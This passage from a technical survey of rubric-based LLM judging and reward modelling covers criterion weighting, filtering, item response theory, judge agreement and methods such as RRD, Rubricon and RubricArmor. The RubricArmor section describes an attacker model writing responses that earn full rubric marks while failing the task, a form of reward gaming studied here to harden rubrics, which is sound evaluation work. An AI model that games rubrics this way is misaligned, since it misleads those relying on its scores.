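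The full method improved accuracy on all five sets of response pairs with each of three judges. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.2% on RubricBench and from 62.5% to 75.9% on a difficult part of RewardBench 2. Majority voting with equal weights accounted for about 6 of the 13 points gained on that part of RewardBench 2. When Pan and colleagues used the weights in training, Qwen3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard reached 76.5%, compared with 61.9% for equal weights.

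These gains require six judgments per criterion and a set of labelled verdicts. The guarantee may also weaken during training, as the policy's responses become less like the labelled cases. A judge's certainty about a criterion also doesn't indicate how important that criterion is. Judges tend to be sure about formatting and unsure about tone or whether advice is sound, so the method could move weight from an essential criterion to easy ones and make the compensation problem worse. Other schemes adjust weights for overlap between criteria, which is part of improving the rubric as a whole.

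Better weights also did little to make up for poor criteria. On RubricBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro with equal weights chose the better response 78.0% of the time with human-checked rubrics, but only 50.1% of the time with model-written ones, which is no better than guessing. Uncertainty weighting raised the figure for model-written rubrics only to 51.5%.

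## Testing and filtering individual criteria

Weights cannot rescue a rubric whose criteria are poor, so many pipelines try to find the poor criteria and delete them. The preference-consistency check in OpenRubrics accepts or rejects only whole rubrics. To test criteria one by one, a developer collects several responses to the same prompt, has a judge apply every criterion to each response, and looks for suspicious patterns in the verdicts:

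| Pattern | Example for the van question | What the test needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response passes | "Mentions both leasing and buying" | Several responses | A fault that these responses happen not to have |
| Every response fails | "States what the van will sell for in five years" | Several responses | A good criterion that only a better model could meet |
| Worse responses pass more often | "Opens with a firm recommendation" | Some way to know which responses are worse | Errors in that ranking |
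| The verdict changes on repetition | "Explains the tax treatment adequately" | Repeated verdicts from one judge | A mistake the judge makes every time |
| Judges disagree | "Suits a small business" | Two or more judges | A mistake that all the judges make |

A criterion that penalises a dangerous mistake looks useless when none of the responses make that mistake, but without it the rubric can't penalise a later model that does. A criterion that every response fails may be impossible to meet, or it may describe something the next generation of models should learn.

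The repetition test's results depend on the judge's settings. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges score some items three times. On news summaries, their measure of disagreement between runs reached 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna, while Claude Haiku 4.5, running at temperature 0, hardly changed its scores. A vague criterion can therefore look stable because the judge's output barely varies. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose a tougher test that adds typos, line breaks or synonyms to the judge's prompt and checks whether the ratings change.

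### The strong–weak edge

To find out whether a criterion rewards the right responses, a developer needs some responses that are probably better than others. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, sample them from two models of very different ability. They then compute the strong–weak edge, a measure they adapted from an earlier method:

edge = (pass rate on the stronger model's responses) − (pass rate on the weaker model's responses)

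Their experiments use five responses from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With those numbers, three van criteria might come out like this:

| Criterion | Strong responses that pass | Weak responses that pass | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the expected resale value | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | +0.47 |
| Mentions both leasing and buying | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Opens with a firm recommendation | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | −0.60 |

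The resale criterion should be kept and the firm recommendation criterion should be removed. The criterion with an edge of 0 does not separate these responses, but Rubricon would keep it because its cut-off is −0.10. Rubricon would remove it only if it were flagged by a second check, in which a model looks for criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet. For a penalty, the signs reverse because weak responses should trigger it more often. Rubricon avoids this by using only positive weights.

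With only eight responses, the pipeline can delete a useful criterion by chance. Suppose strong responses meet a criterion 70% of the time and weak ones 50%. Even with a perfect judge, the criterion's edge would fall below −0.10 in about 18% of samples, and the pipeline would delete it. Tkachenko and colleagues collect three verdicts on each response, which reduces noise from the judge but not from the choice of responses. *Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing* (2026) applies a stricter test to its criteria, which score how well a system chooses between models. Each criterion must predict good choices at the 5% significance level, after a correction for the number of criteria tested. Without the correction, about one useless criterion in twenty would pass by chance.

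Filtering by edge also assumes that the stronger model's answer is better. Tkachenko and colleagues concede that this isn't guaranteed, but argue that a sensible choice of models makes exceptions unlikely. That is reasonable for models as far apart as GPT-5.1 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. However, a criterion gets a positive edge if it rewards anything the stronger model does more often. If GPT-5.1 uses more tables, "presents the costs in a table" looks like a good criterion. If it also tends to write longer answers, "takes under two minutes to read" gets a negative edge, and the pipeline deletes a criterion that a busy owner might care about. A criterion that separates two models this far apart also may not separate two strong answers.

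The measured benefit is small. Deleting criteria raised the average rank correlation with expert-written rubrics from 0.395 to 0.408 and cut the average rubric from 31.0 criteria to 26.7. Both deletion rules were applied together, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the edge. When Tkachenko and colleagues used only the edge to pick the best of five draft rubrics, the correlation rose only from 0.359 to 0.364.

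Criteria can be tested against human preferences instead of relying on the assumption about models. *PReMISE* (2026) keeps a criterion only if the human-preferred response scores higher on it in a large enough share of response pairs. This removes criteria such as length, where the two responses' scores differ in many pairs but the preferred response scores higher only about half the time.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) instead edits the responses themselves. In one example, the task is a multiple-choice question and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps before the answer. Editing a good response to violate the criterion removes its whole justification, so a model that compares the two versions prefers the original, which seems to support the criterion. But when the method splits another response's one-step justification into two steps, the comparison ends in a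 tie, and the method rejects the criterion. For the van question, the equivalent would be to add a table to an answer without one and see whether the answer improves. The result still depends on the comparing model's preferences, but no longer on the stronger model's other habits.

### Two filtering pipelines

Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, generated far more criteria than they needed and discarded most of them. They took 104 questions from users of a financial research service and collected reports on each from ten AI systems. Models then read the reports and wrote 14,450 yes/no criteria, about 139 per question, which went through two filters:

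1. **Agreement.** GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro judged every report. A criterion stayed only if all three agreed on all ten reports, and 3,687 criteria (26%) did.
2. **Discrimination.** At least one report had to pass and at least one had to fail. This removed another 1,087 criteria, of which 1,056 were ones that every report passed and only 31 were ones that every report failed.

The final set has 2,600 criteria, or 25 per question. The generator clearly wrote many criteria that were too easy. Few were impossible, but that is less informative because models wrote the criteria from these same reports, so at least one report would usually meet each criterion.

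*Prosa*, the benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, started with 12,920 criteria for 1,000 conversations and answers from 16 models. Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) supplied the verdicts, and a majority of two was enough for the first three of its five filters:

- *Trivial*: all 16 models pass.
- *Impossible*: all 16 models fail.
- *Misaligned*: the two highest-scoring models fail and the lowest-scoring one passes.
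- *Unstable*: the verdict on one model's answer changes across three runs of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0.
- *Empty question*: no criterion for the conversation survives.

Together, the filters removed 4,512 criteria (35%) and 19 conversations. The paper gives no separate count for each filter. The loss was much milder than in FinResearchBench II, probably because the judges did not have to be unanimous.

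FinResearchBench II and *Prosa* both report that filtering spreads the systems' scores further apart, but this is mostly because the scores are divided by fewer criteria. In FinResearchBench II, the gap between the best and worst published systems grows from 25.63 to 36.35 percentage points when the discrimination filter removes 1,087 criteria. Those criteria gave every system the same verdict, so removing them only changes the divisor from 3,687 to 2,600. Multiplying 25.63 by 3,687/2,600 gives 36.35, and the ranking of the systems does not change. In *Prosa*, the gap between top and bottom rises from 33.3 to 48.9 points. It would have risen to 51.2 if every deleted criterion had given all models the same verdict. A wider spread is easier to read and requires fewer verdicts, but it is not evidence that the ranking is more accurate.

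*Prosa*'s judges agreed on the positions of at least 14 of the 16 models before filtering and all 16 afterwards. Some of that improvement comes from the misalignment filter, which deletes criteria that contradict the existing ranking. *Prosa* does not compare that ranking with human judgments, so it does not show whether the ranking is right. To check whether their filter favoured the systems used to choose the criteria, Luan and colleagues repeated the selection with only seven of the ten systems and then ranked all ten. On average, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.978 with the original.

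### Item response theory

These filters treat a criterion that nine of ten reports pass like one that five pass. They also give no idea of what will happen when better systems arrive. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical framework from educational testing, can address both problems. It treats each criterion as an exam question and each system (or single response) as a student with some level of ability. By convention, average ability is 0 and one unit is a standard deviation. The most common version gives the probability that a student of ability θ passes as

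P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the criterion's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, controls how quickly the chance rises around that point. With a high *a*, nearly everyone below *b* fails and nearly everyone above it passes. With an *a* close to 0, ability hardly affects the chance of passing.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to five yes/no criteria for judging search results. The criterion of whether a document's topic is clearly related to the query had a difficulty of −2.57 and a discrimination of 1.17. Whether the document "directly answers" the question had a difficulty of 0.71 and almost the same discrimination. The hardest criterion, whether the document treats its topic in depth, had a difficulty of 4.12 and the lowest discrimination, 0.69.

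The framework then measures how much a verdict reveals about ability. This quantity, the information, is

information = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

It peaks when the chance of passing is 50%, because that is when the verdict is hardest to predict. Suppose "subtracts the expected resale value" has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0. An average model passes half the time, so the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0. A model with ability 2 passes 98% of the time, and the information falls to about 0.07. A harder criterion, perhaps one about the charge for ending the lease early, behaves differently:

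| Ability of the model | Resale value (difficulty 0): chance of passing | Information | Early-termination charge (difficulty 2): chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 88% | 0.42 |

At ability 2, the early-termination criterion provides about as much information as 14 criteria like the one on resale value. A filter that uses only results from today's average models might delete this criterion as impossible to meet.

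This loss of information matters in training, where the policy is supposed to improve. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% to 81% of criteria produced the same verdict for every rollout in a group. Its method updates estimates of each criterion's difficulty and discrimination as the policy changes, and can restrict judging to the criteria predicted to be most informative. With half the criteria, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric, on average across four datasets. Judge requests on the medical and science data fell by 49%. But the choice of criteria accounts for little of the performance, because a random half with the same reward calculation came within about 0.4 points.

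IRT assumes that one underlying quality explains all the verdicts, and that the verdicts are independent once that quality is known. Two criteria on mileage limits break the independence assumption, and an answer that is excellent on tax but poor on cash flow doesn't fit a single quality. Discrimination is also hard to estimate from a handful of systems. A simpler statistic for small samples is the correlation between an item's scores and the total on all the other items. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies this statistic to 30 test scenarios. The correlations range from −0.02 to 0.95, and the five scenarios below 0.2 are candidates for removal.

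### CalibratedRubric: selection within a budget

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on FinResearchBench II and begins by pointing out that its agreement filter rejects more criteria as reports are added, even if the criteria are no worse. If each judge independently gets 4.5% of verdicts wrong, three judges agree on one report about 87% of the time and on all ten reports about 25% of the time, close to the 26% of criteria that actually survived. Only 6.5% would survive with 20 reports, and 0.4% with 40. The actual share falls more slowly because some criteria are easier to judge than others. In a sample of 843 criteria, the share that passed both filters peaked at 22% with four systems and fell to 16% with twelve.

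CalibratedRubric replaces the all-or-nothing rules with estimates:

1. **Estimated agreement.** For each criterion, it counts the reports on which all judges agree, adds 1, and divides by the number of reports plus 2. Agreement on ten of ten reports gives 11/12, or 0.92, nine gives 0.83 and eight gives 0.75. A threshold of 0.80 therefore tolerates one disagreement in ten. The added numbers stop a very small sample from producing false certainty, so agreement on two of two reports gives only 0.75.
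2. **Item information.** It fits an IRT model to the majority verdicts and calculates each criterion's information at 41 levels of ability. A criterion that gives every system the same verdict gets zero.
3. **Selection.** Starting from an empty list, it repeatedly adds the criterion that most increases the average of ln(1 + total information) across ability levels, with more weight on levels near the middle. It stops when the list reaches the budget.

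The logarithm discourages choosing criteria that nearly repeat each other. If the chosen criteria already supply 3 units of information at some level, another unit there adds ln(5/4), or 0.22, compared with ln 2, or 0.69, at a level that has none. So after choosing several criteria that distinguish between mediocre van answers, the method tends to add one that distinguishes between good answers. If the model's assumptions hold, adding criteria one at a time in this way guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. Each selected criterion then counts toward the score in proportion to its information.

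The agreement estimate gave mixed results. On a legal benchmark with human labels, filtering at a threshold of 0.80 raised the judges' agreement with people from 0.604 to 0.743, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on two sets of finance criteria rose from 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.97, but models supplied those labels, so the gain mainly shows that judges who agree with each other also agree with other models. The legal gain came from removing criteria that were hard for the judges, not from better judging. For individual legal criteria, estimated agreement only weakly predicted whether the judges would match the human labels (correlation 0.13).

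The evidence for selection is stronger. The method needed 49 criteria on investment decisions to reproduce a reference ranking of 15 financial research systems at a correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. On questions about evidence, the method needed 28 and random selection needed 51. Chen and colleagues drew the reference ranking from a separate half of the criteria, which fairly tests whether fewer criteria can reproduce the ranking but not whether the ranking is correct. Using the logarithm instead of simply taking the most informative criteria raised accuracy by less than 0.01 on a scale that runs up to 1. In five of the six datasets, a model in which every criterion has the same discrimination did better on standard statistical checks. Most of the reduction in criteria therefore seems to come from choosing ones of suitable difficulty.

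These savings start only after judges have scored the full pool once, so the method suits benchmarks on which many later systems will be tested. Because it picks criteria based on systems already tested, the list will become less informative as models improve.

### When judges share the same mistakes

Every agreement filter depends on the idea that several judges are unlikely to make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

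*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth only 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. With the same correlation, a panel of three like the one in FinResearchBench II would be worth 1.7 judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for choices between pairs of responses, where ten judges were worth about 3.5.

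The rubric itself can also produce agreement. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that giving judges just a shared set of names for the dimensions of quality more than doubled the correlation between their scores. This isn't a fault in itself, since a rubric is meant to give judges a common standard, but judges can agree closely on a standard that has little to do with quality. For example, three judges will nearly always agree on whether the van answer contains a table.

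Han and Kim tested whether raising agreement among judges also raises their agreement with people. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts of each rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a chance-corrected scale, but their agreement with experts changed by −0.007, well within the margin of error. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved reliably. Rewriting randomly chosen parts instead gave slightly higher agreement with people on all three datasets, though the differences could be chance. Unlike a filter, this procedure keeps the difficult criteria, so it can't raise agreement by making the rubric easier to apply.

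FinResearchBench II, however, offers some evidence that shared bias seems to be a minor problem when the question is whether a report meets a fairly concrete criterion. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, judged 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a report. When the analysts and the model judges were each unanimous, the two panels agreed 98.7% of the time. The analysts did not judge whether each criterion belonged in the rubric, and agreement on verdicts cannot show that it did.

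### Criteria that need expertise

Strict agreement filters may also delete criteria that people agree on but models do not. In the same sample, the model judges split on 616 pairings. The analysts were unanimous on 245 of these (40%), so the criterion was clear enough to people who knew the field. They split on the other 371, where the models' disagreement was a reasonable sign of a problem with the criterion. The risk of wrongly deleting a criterion grows over ten reports, since one split verdict is enough to delete it. If the 245 cases were spread at random, nearly half of all criteria would have at least one, though the cases probably cluster on certain criteria.

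Criteria that call for interpretation appear to be at greatest risk of removal. When Luan and colleagues repeated one judge's verdicts three times, 10.0% changed on criteria about insight and 6.9% on criteria about following instructions. The difference is modest, and they do not report how many criteria of each kind survived the filters. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) found a much larger difference between criteria in 26 answers about research papers. Two judges' scores correlated at 0.81 on whether an answer combined at least two papers, which a judge can count, but at only 0.04 on whether its claims were well grounded. An agreement filter would keep the first criterion and delete the second, which probably matters more to a reader.

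Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench verdicts described earlier, so even with expert graders, requiring unanimity across ten responses would remove many criteria that physicians had written themselves. Sending the contested verdicts to an expert before deleting any criteria would be less wasteful. In the FinResearchBench II sample, the expert would have reviewed 15% of the pairings. The expert could keep the criteria that are clear to a specialist and rewrite or drop the rest.

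## Improving the rubric as a whole

Deleting bad criteria cannot supply missing ones, and a rubric made up entirely of sound criteria can still rank responses badly. Take these four criteria for the van question, all with equal weight:

- Compares the cost of leasing and buying
- Mentions that leases limit mileage
- Warns of a charge for exceeding the mileage limit
- Avoids financial jargon

Response A works out the cost of each option over five years, including tax and resale value, but omits mileage and scores 2/4. Response B compares only the monthly payments, mentions the mileage limit and the charge, and scores 4/4. Each criterion is reasonable, so a filter that tests criteria one by one might keep all four. But the set as a whole doesn't check tax, its first criterion is so broad that both responses meet it, and its second and third criteria give B two points for much the same knowledge.

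### Splitting broad criteria

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, address all three problems with a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD):

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four responses to the prompt. The generator reads all eight and drafts a rubric of yes/no criteria.
2. A judge applies each criterion to the eight responses. If more than two responses meet it, the generator writes two narrower criteria that should keep anything important in the original.
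3. Two filters check the results. One removes criteria that favour responses from Llama 3 8B over those from GPT-4o, the test from which Tkachenko and colleagues adapted the strong–weak edge. The other removes a criterion if a model finds that an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, or contradicts it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A formula sets the weights so that overlapping criteria count for less.

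All eight responses to the van question would probably meet the criterion "compares the cost of leasing and buying". The generator might split that criterion into "subtracts the expected resale value from the cost of buying" and "covers the same number of years for both options". If five responses subtract the resale value, the generator splits the resale criterion again. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds.

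The researchers tested whether the rubrics helped a judge pick the better of two responses. They used 350 JudgeBench pairs, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and about 10,200 pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which records human preferences between chatbots. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
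| Written from the prompt only | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with the sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Chasing the Tail | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Full RRD | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Prompt-only rubrics scored 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. Ties may explain this result. A judge using a rubric prefers a response only if its score is strictly higher, and a short list of easy criteria produces many equal scores. If ties counted as errors, some of RRD's advantage comes from having more criteria to break ties.

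On JudgeBench, most of the improvement over prompt-only rubrics comes from showing sample responses to the generator. Splitting and filtering add another 3.2 points, or 11 pairs, which could be chance. PPE provides stronger evidence that these steps help. Rubrics written with sample responses did worse there than no rubric, while RRD with equal weights did 4.1 points better than no rubric.

The source of the samples also matters a great deal. Full RRD scored 62.3% on JudgeBench with samples from GPT-4o alone and 72.4% with samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Gemini is the stronger reasoner, so its responses probably gave the generator better examples of correct solutions. The ablations vary the samples and the stopping point but never remove the splitting or either filter, so the contribution of each is unknown.

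Two later papers that propose rival methods tested RRD with equal weights on nine sets of response pairs, giving half credit for ties. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RRD raised average accuracy over plain prompting from 70.1% to 72.1%. *Rubrics on Trial*, which has the same first author, reports a rise from 71.1% to 71.6%. Accuracy changed much more on some types of question, rising 11 to 14 points on reasoning and falling 9 to 10 on safety. Shen and colleagues themselves warn that the filter that favors the stronger model's habits can go wrong where people value caution, brevity or a refusal, and they recommend switching it off in such domains. The losses on safety fit this warning, although neither paper tested the filter separately.

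Splitting can also go too far. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user wants an email that sells website speed services and is as short as possible. The first draft of the rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a rule against technical detail. The final version has 30, including criteria for an analogy, a case study, statistics and the technical tools used, and two for mentioning search rankings. It no longer has the word limit, and an email that met every criterion could hardly be short.

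In another example, the question is how many apples are left if there are ten today and one was eaten yesterday. RRD adds two criteria about imaginative storytelling, so the plain answer "10" loses points. RRD relies on the assumption that when several responses meet a criterion, some finer difference between them deserves a reward, but for a simple question there may be no such difference.

Training with full RRD rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills, from 77.9% to 82.8%. Training with rubrics written from sample responses raised it to 79.2%. The paper also reports that reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier methods. These increases may not be comparable, because each method's reward appears to come from its own rubrics, and a stricter rubric starts with lower scores, which leaves more room for a percentage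 increase.

### Weighting criteria that overlap

The theory behind RRD treats each criterion as a noisy voter on which of two responses is better. A criterion's edge, *μ*, is how strongly its vote leans toward the truly better response on average. Unlike the strong–weak edge, it depends on the true preference and not on which model wrote what. If *w* is the list of weights, *μ* the list of edges and Σ the covariance matrix of the noise in the votes, then

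probability of choosing the worse response ≤ exp(−½ × (*w*ᵀ*μ*)² ÷ (*w*ᵀΣ*w*))

The fraction divides the squared strength of the combined signal by the variance of the combined noise. A larger ratio lowers the limit on the error. Adding a criterion with a positive edge raises the numerator, but if its errors overlap with another criterion's, it also raises the denominator.

If all *m* criteria have the same edge, unit variance and the same pairwise correlation ρ, equal weights give a ratio of *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), in units of the squared edge. The same formula gives the number of independent votes in a panel of judges. When ρ is 0.3, seven criteria give a ratio of 2.5 and twenty give 3.0, and the ratio can't exceed about 3.3 however many are added. Lengthening a rubric therefore helps much less when its criteria are correlated.

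Weights can recover some of the loss. Suppose the van rubric has two criteria on mileage, with votes correlated at 0.8, and one on tax that is independent of both. All three have the same edge and unit variance. With equal weights, the signal is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 edges and the noise variance is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, so the ratio is 9 ÷ 4.6, or 1.96. Other weights do slightly better:

| Weighting | Each mileage criterion | Tax criterion | Ratio |
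|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1.96 |
| Whitened (RRD) | 0.75 | 1 | 2.07 |
| Optimal | 0.56 | 1 | 2.11 |

The optimal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹*μ*, but the edges *μ* are unknown without labelled pairs. RRD instead multiplies Σ^(−1/2) by a vector of ones. This removes the correlations between the signals, a step called whitening, and treats the resulting signals as equally informative, which is the safest choice when there is no information about which signal matters more.

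The benefit in this example is tiny. If each edge is 0.5, the limit on the error falls from 0.78 to 0.77. Both values are far above the 0.5 error from guessing, so the formula is useful for seeing what helps, not for predicting accuracy. In practice, Σ also has to be estimated from data. Eight responses are too few for 20 criteria, because the estimated matrix has no inverse without a correction.

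Whitening has made little difference in experiments. In Shen and colleagues' results, it did 0.9 to 1.1 points better than weights chosen by GPT-4o. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the weights. Replacing the generator's importance scores with weights from whitening lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 72.2% with one judge and raised it from 73.0% to 73.3% with another.

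### Looking for what is missing

RRD creates new criteria by splitting old ones, so a subject that the first draft leaves out, such as tax, may never come up. Rubricon, the pipeline by Tkachenko and colleagues, looks for missing subjects directly. Its first stage, *Generate-and-Select*, has GPT-5.1 write five drafts from the prompt and some of the stronger model's responses. It keeps the draft whose criteria have the highest average strong–weak edge. The second stage, *Add*, has four steps:

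1. *Gap fill* takes criteria from the four rejected drafts if they cover something new.
2. *Prompt coverage* breaks the prompt into single requirements and writes a criterion for any that the rubric misses.
3. *Negative probing* has the model write deliberately bad responses whose faults the rubric might overlook. A reviewer that sees only the prompt and one response lists its faults, and another call turns any uncovered fault into a criterion.
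4. *Completeness probing* has the model write a response that meets every criterion. A reviewer, again without seeing the rubric, lists what a good answer would still need.

For the van question, a response written for the fourth step might cover resale value, tax and mileage, as the rubric requires. The reviewer could then point out that the owner still doesn't know what happens to the lease if the business closes. This would lead to a new criterion about ending the lease early.

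The last stage, *Prune*, deletes criteria that have a clearly negative edge or that an evasive answer could meet. Add and Prune can then run again on the result. After each step, the researchers used the rubrics to rank new responses from eight models and measured the rank correlation with expert-written rubrics, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Rubric after | Criteria | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
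| One draft | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Choosing the best of five | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Prune | 26.7 | 0.408 |
| Second round of Add and Prune | 32.3 | 0.428 |

The two probes account for about two thirds of the improvement in the first round. Gap fill and prompt coverage added four criteria but had no measurable benefit. A likely reason is that those steps only compare one text about the task with another, whereas a probe produces an actual flawed response. The probes helped most on PRBench's legal and financial questions, where the correlation rose from 0.417 to 0.486.

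Pooling all five drafts, with duplicates left in, produced rubrics that reached 0.402, almost as good as a full round of refinement. Duplicates therefore seem to do less harm than RRD's theory suggests. Perhaps a point that appears in every draft is usually important, and the repetition gives it a suitably high weight. The pooled rubrics averaged 103 criteria, though, so scoring a response took about three times as many verdicts as with the finished Rubricon rubrics. Having models remove near-duplicates did not consistently help. A strict rule deleted distinct criteria, and a cautious one left duplicates in.

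One published case shows why added criteria need pruning. A user reports that a friend has eaten peanuts and now has a swollen throat and trouble breathing. Across eight responses, the ranking from the first draft of the rubric correlated with the physicians' ranking at 0.61. The correlation fell to 0.42 after Add and rose to 0.93 after Prune. One added criterion penalised any response that stated with certainty that this was or was not anaphylaxis, so it marked down a response that plainly named the condition and told the user to call 911. Prune removed that criterion as misaligned.

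Prune also removed a criterion against dangerous advice, such as making the friend walk or exercise, because weak answers could easily meet it. As described earlier, a later model could then give such advice without being penalised.

Rubricon's rubrics also worked better than RRD's for training. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.739 on 500 held-out HealthBench prompts after training with Rubricon's rubrics and 0.708 with RRD's. The lead stayed at about 0.03 when two other judges rescored the answers. A later section compares Rubricon with other generators.

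### Several writers and harder criteria

Rubric drafts from a single model may all miss the same thing. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines drafts from different models to build a dataset of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. Models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each write a rubric from the prompt, a reference response and a list of principles, such as that each criterion should test only one thing. Another model call then merges the drafts, combining duplicates and resolving conflicts.

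The last step, *difficulty evolution*, resembles the method in Chasing the Tail. A model examines two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for whatever makes a response exceptional. For example, a check that code is correct becomes a check that it handles an edge case in linear time. Even Qwen3-235B meets only about 60% of the weighted criteria in the resulting rubrics.

To measure each step, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with rubrics from successively longer versions of the pipeline and tested it on two medical benchmarks:

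| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One draft by GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Principles and a reference response added | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Drafts from several models merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Merging drafts from several models helped less than giving a single model better input. The harder criteria added 3.9 points on LLMEval-Med but only 1.2 on HealthBench, so their value is less certain than the first change's. The model reached 69.3 on HealthBench after extra fine-tuning on high-scoring answers from GPT-5.1, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5.

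Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for the questions in Rubrics as Rewards. A policy trained with the original medical rubrics scored 47.7 on HealthBench, and one trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1. The gap is weak evidence for the pipeline itself, because GPT-4o wrote the original rubrics and much newer models wrote the new ones. In the table above, a policy trained with a single plain draft by GPT-5.1 scored 60.9, although with different prompts.

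RubricHub does not test whether weaker responses meet a criterion more often than better ones. The principles call for 3 to 25 criteria per rubric, but RubricHub's medical and writing rubrics average more than 30.

### Attacking the rubric

Rubricon's probes turn a reviewer's complaints into criteria without checking that the new criteria would catch the flawed response. RubricArmor, the method of Yang and colleagues, adds this check and repeats the process for up to seven rounds:

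1. An attacker model writes a response that tries to meet every criterion while failing at the task, and names the defect.
2. A judge confirms that the response gets full marks. A separate model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands only if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

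An attacker could answer the van question by comparing three years of lease payments with five years of ownership costs. If the answer also covered resale value, tax and mileage, it might get full marks even though the comparison is worthless. To fix this, the rubric's writers could add a criterion that both options must cover the same period, or make the criterion on total cost more exact.

With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the generator, RubricArmor averaged 77.1% on the nine sets of response pairs, compared with 70.1% for plain prompting and 74.0% for Chasing the Tail. On JudgeBench, its rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7, while RRD's had reached about 20. Closing loopholes in the wording of existing criteria can evidently help as much as adding new ones. However, the gain depends heavily on the generator. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite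 but only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, which already scored 85.4% with plain prompting.

Writing out the flawed response seems to help. When the attacker only described possible defects, the average fell to 71.7%. When it wrote a response that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect, the average was 72.8%. Both variants also skipped the independent confirmation of the defect, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of the confirmation.

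A repair loop only looks for reasons to make the rubric stricter, which can add needless demands. *Rubrics on Trial* focuses on this risk. It starts with an empty rubric and in each round proposes a new criterion or splits an existing one. Each proposed criterion must pass the two comparisons of edited responses described in the previous section. Editing one response to violate the criterion must make it worse, and editing another, strong response to meet the criterion must improve it.

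The researchers compare responses because models are bad at comparing rubrics. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from public benchmarks and asked a model which version was better. Reading only the rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the original in 40% of HealthBench cases. When it compared responses written to satisfy each version, it was right in 91%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 15% and 76%. The models presumably erred because an extra criterion makes a rubric look more thorough. These results cast doubt on any quality check in which a model reads the rubric without responses, such as the rating from 0 to 4 used to train the generator for research reports.

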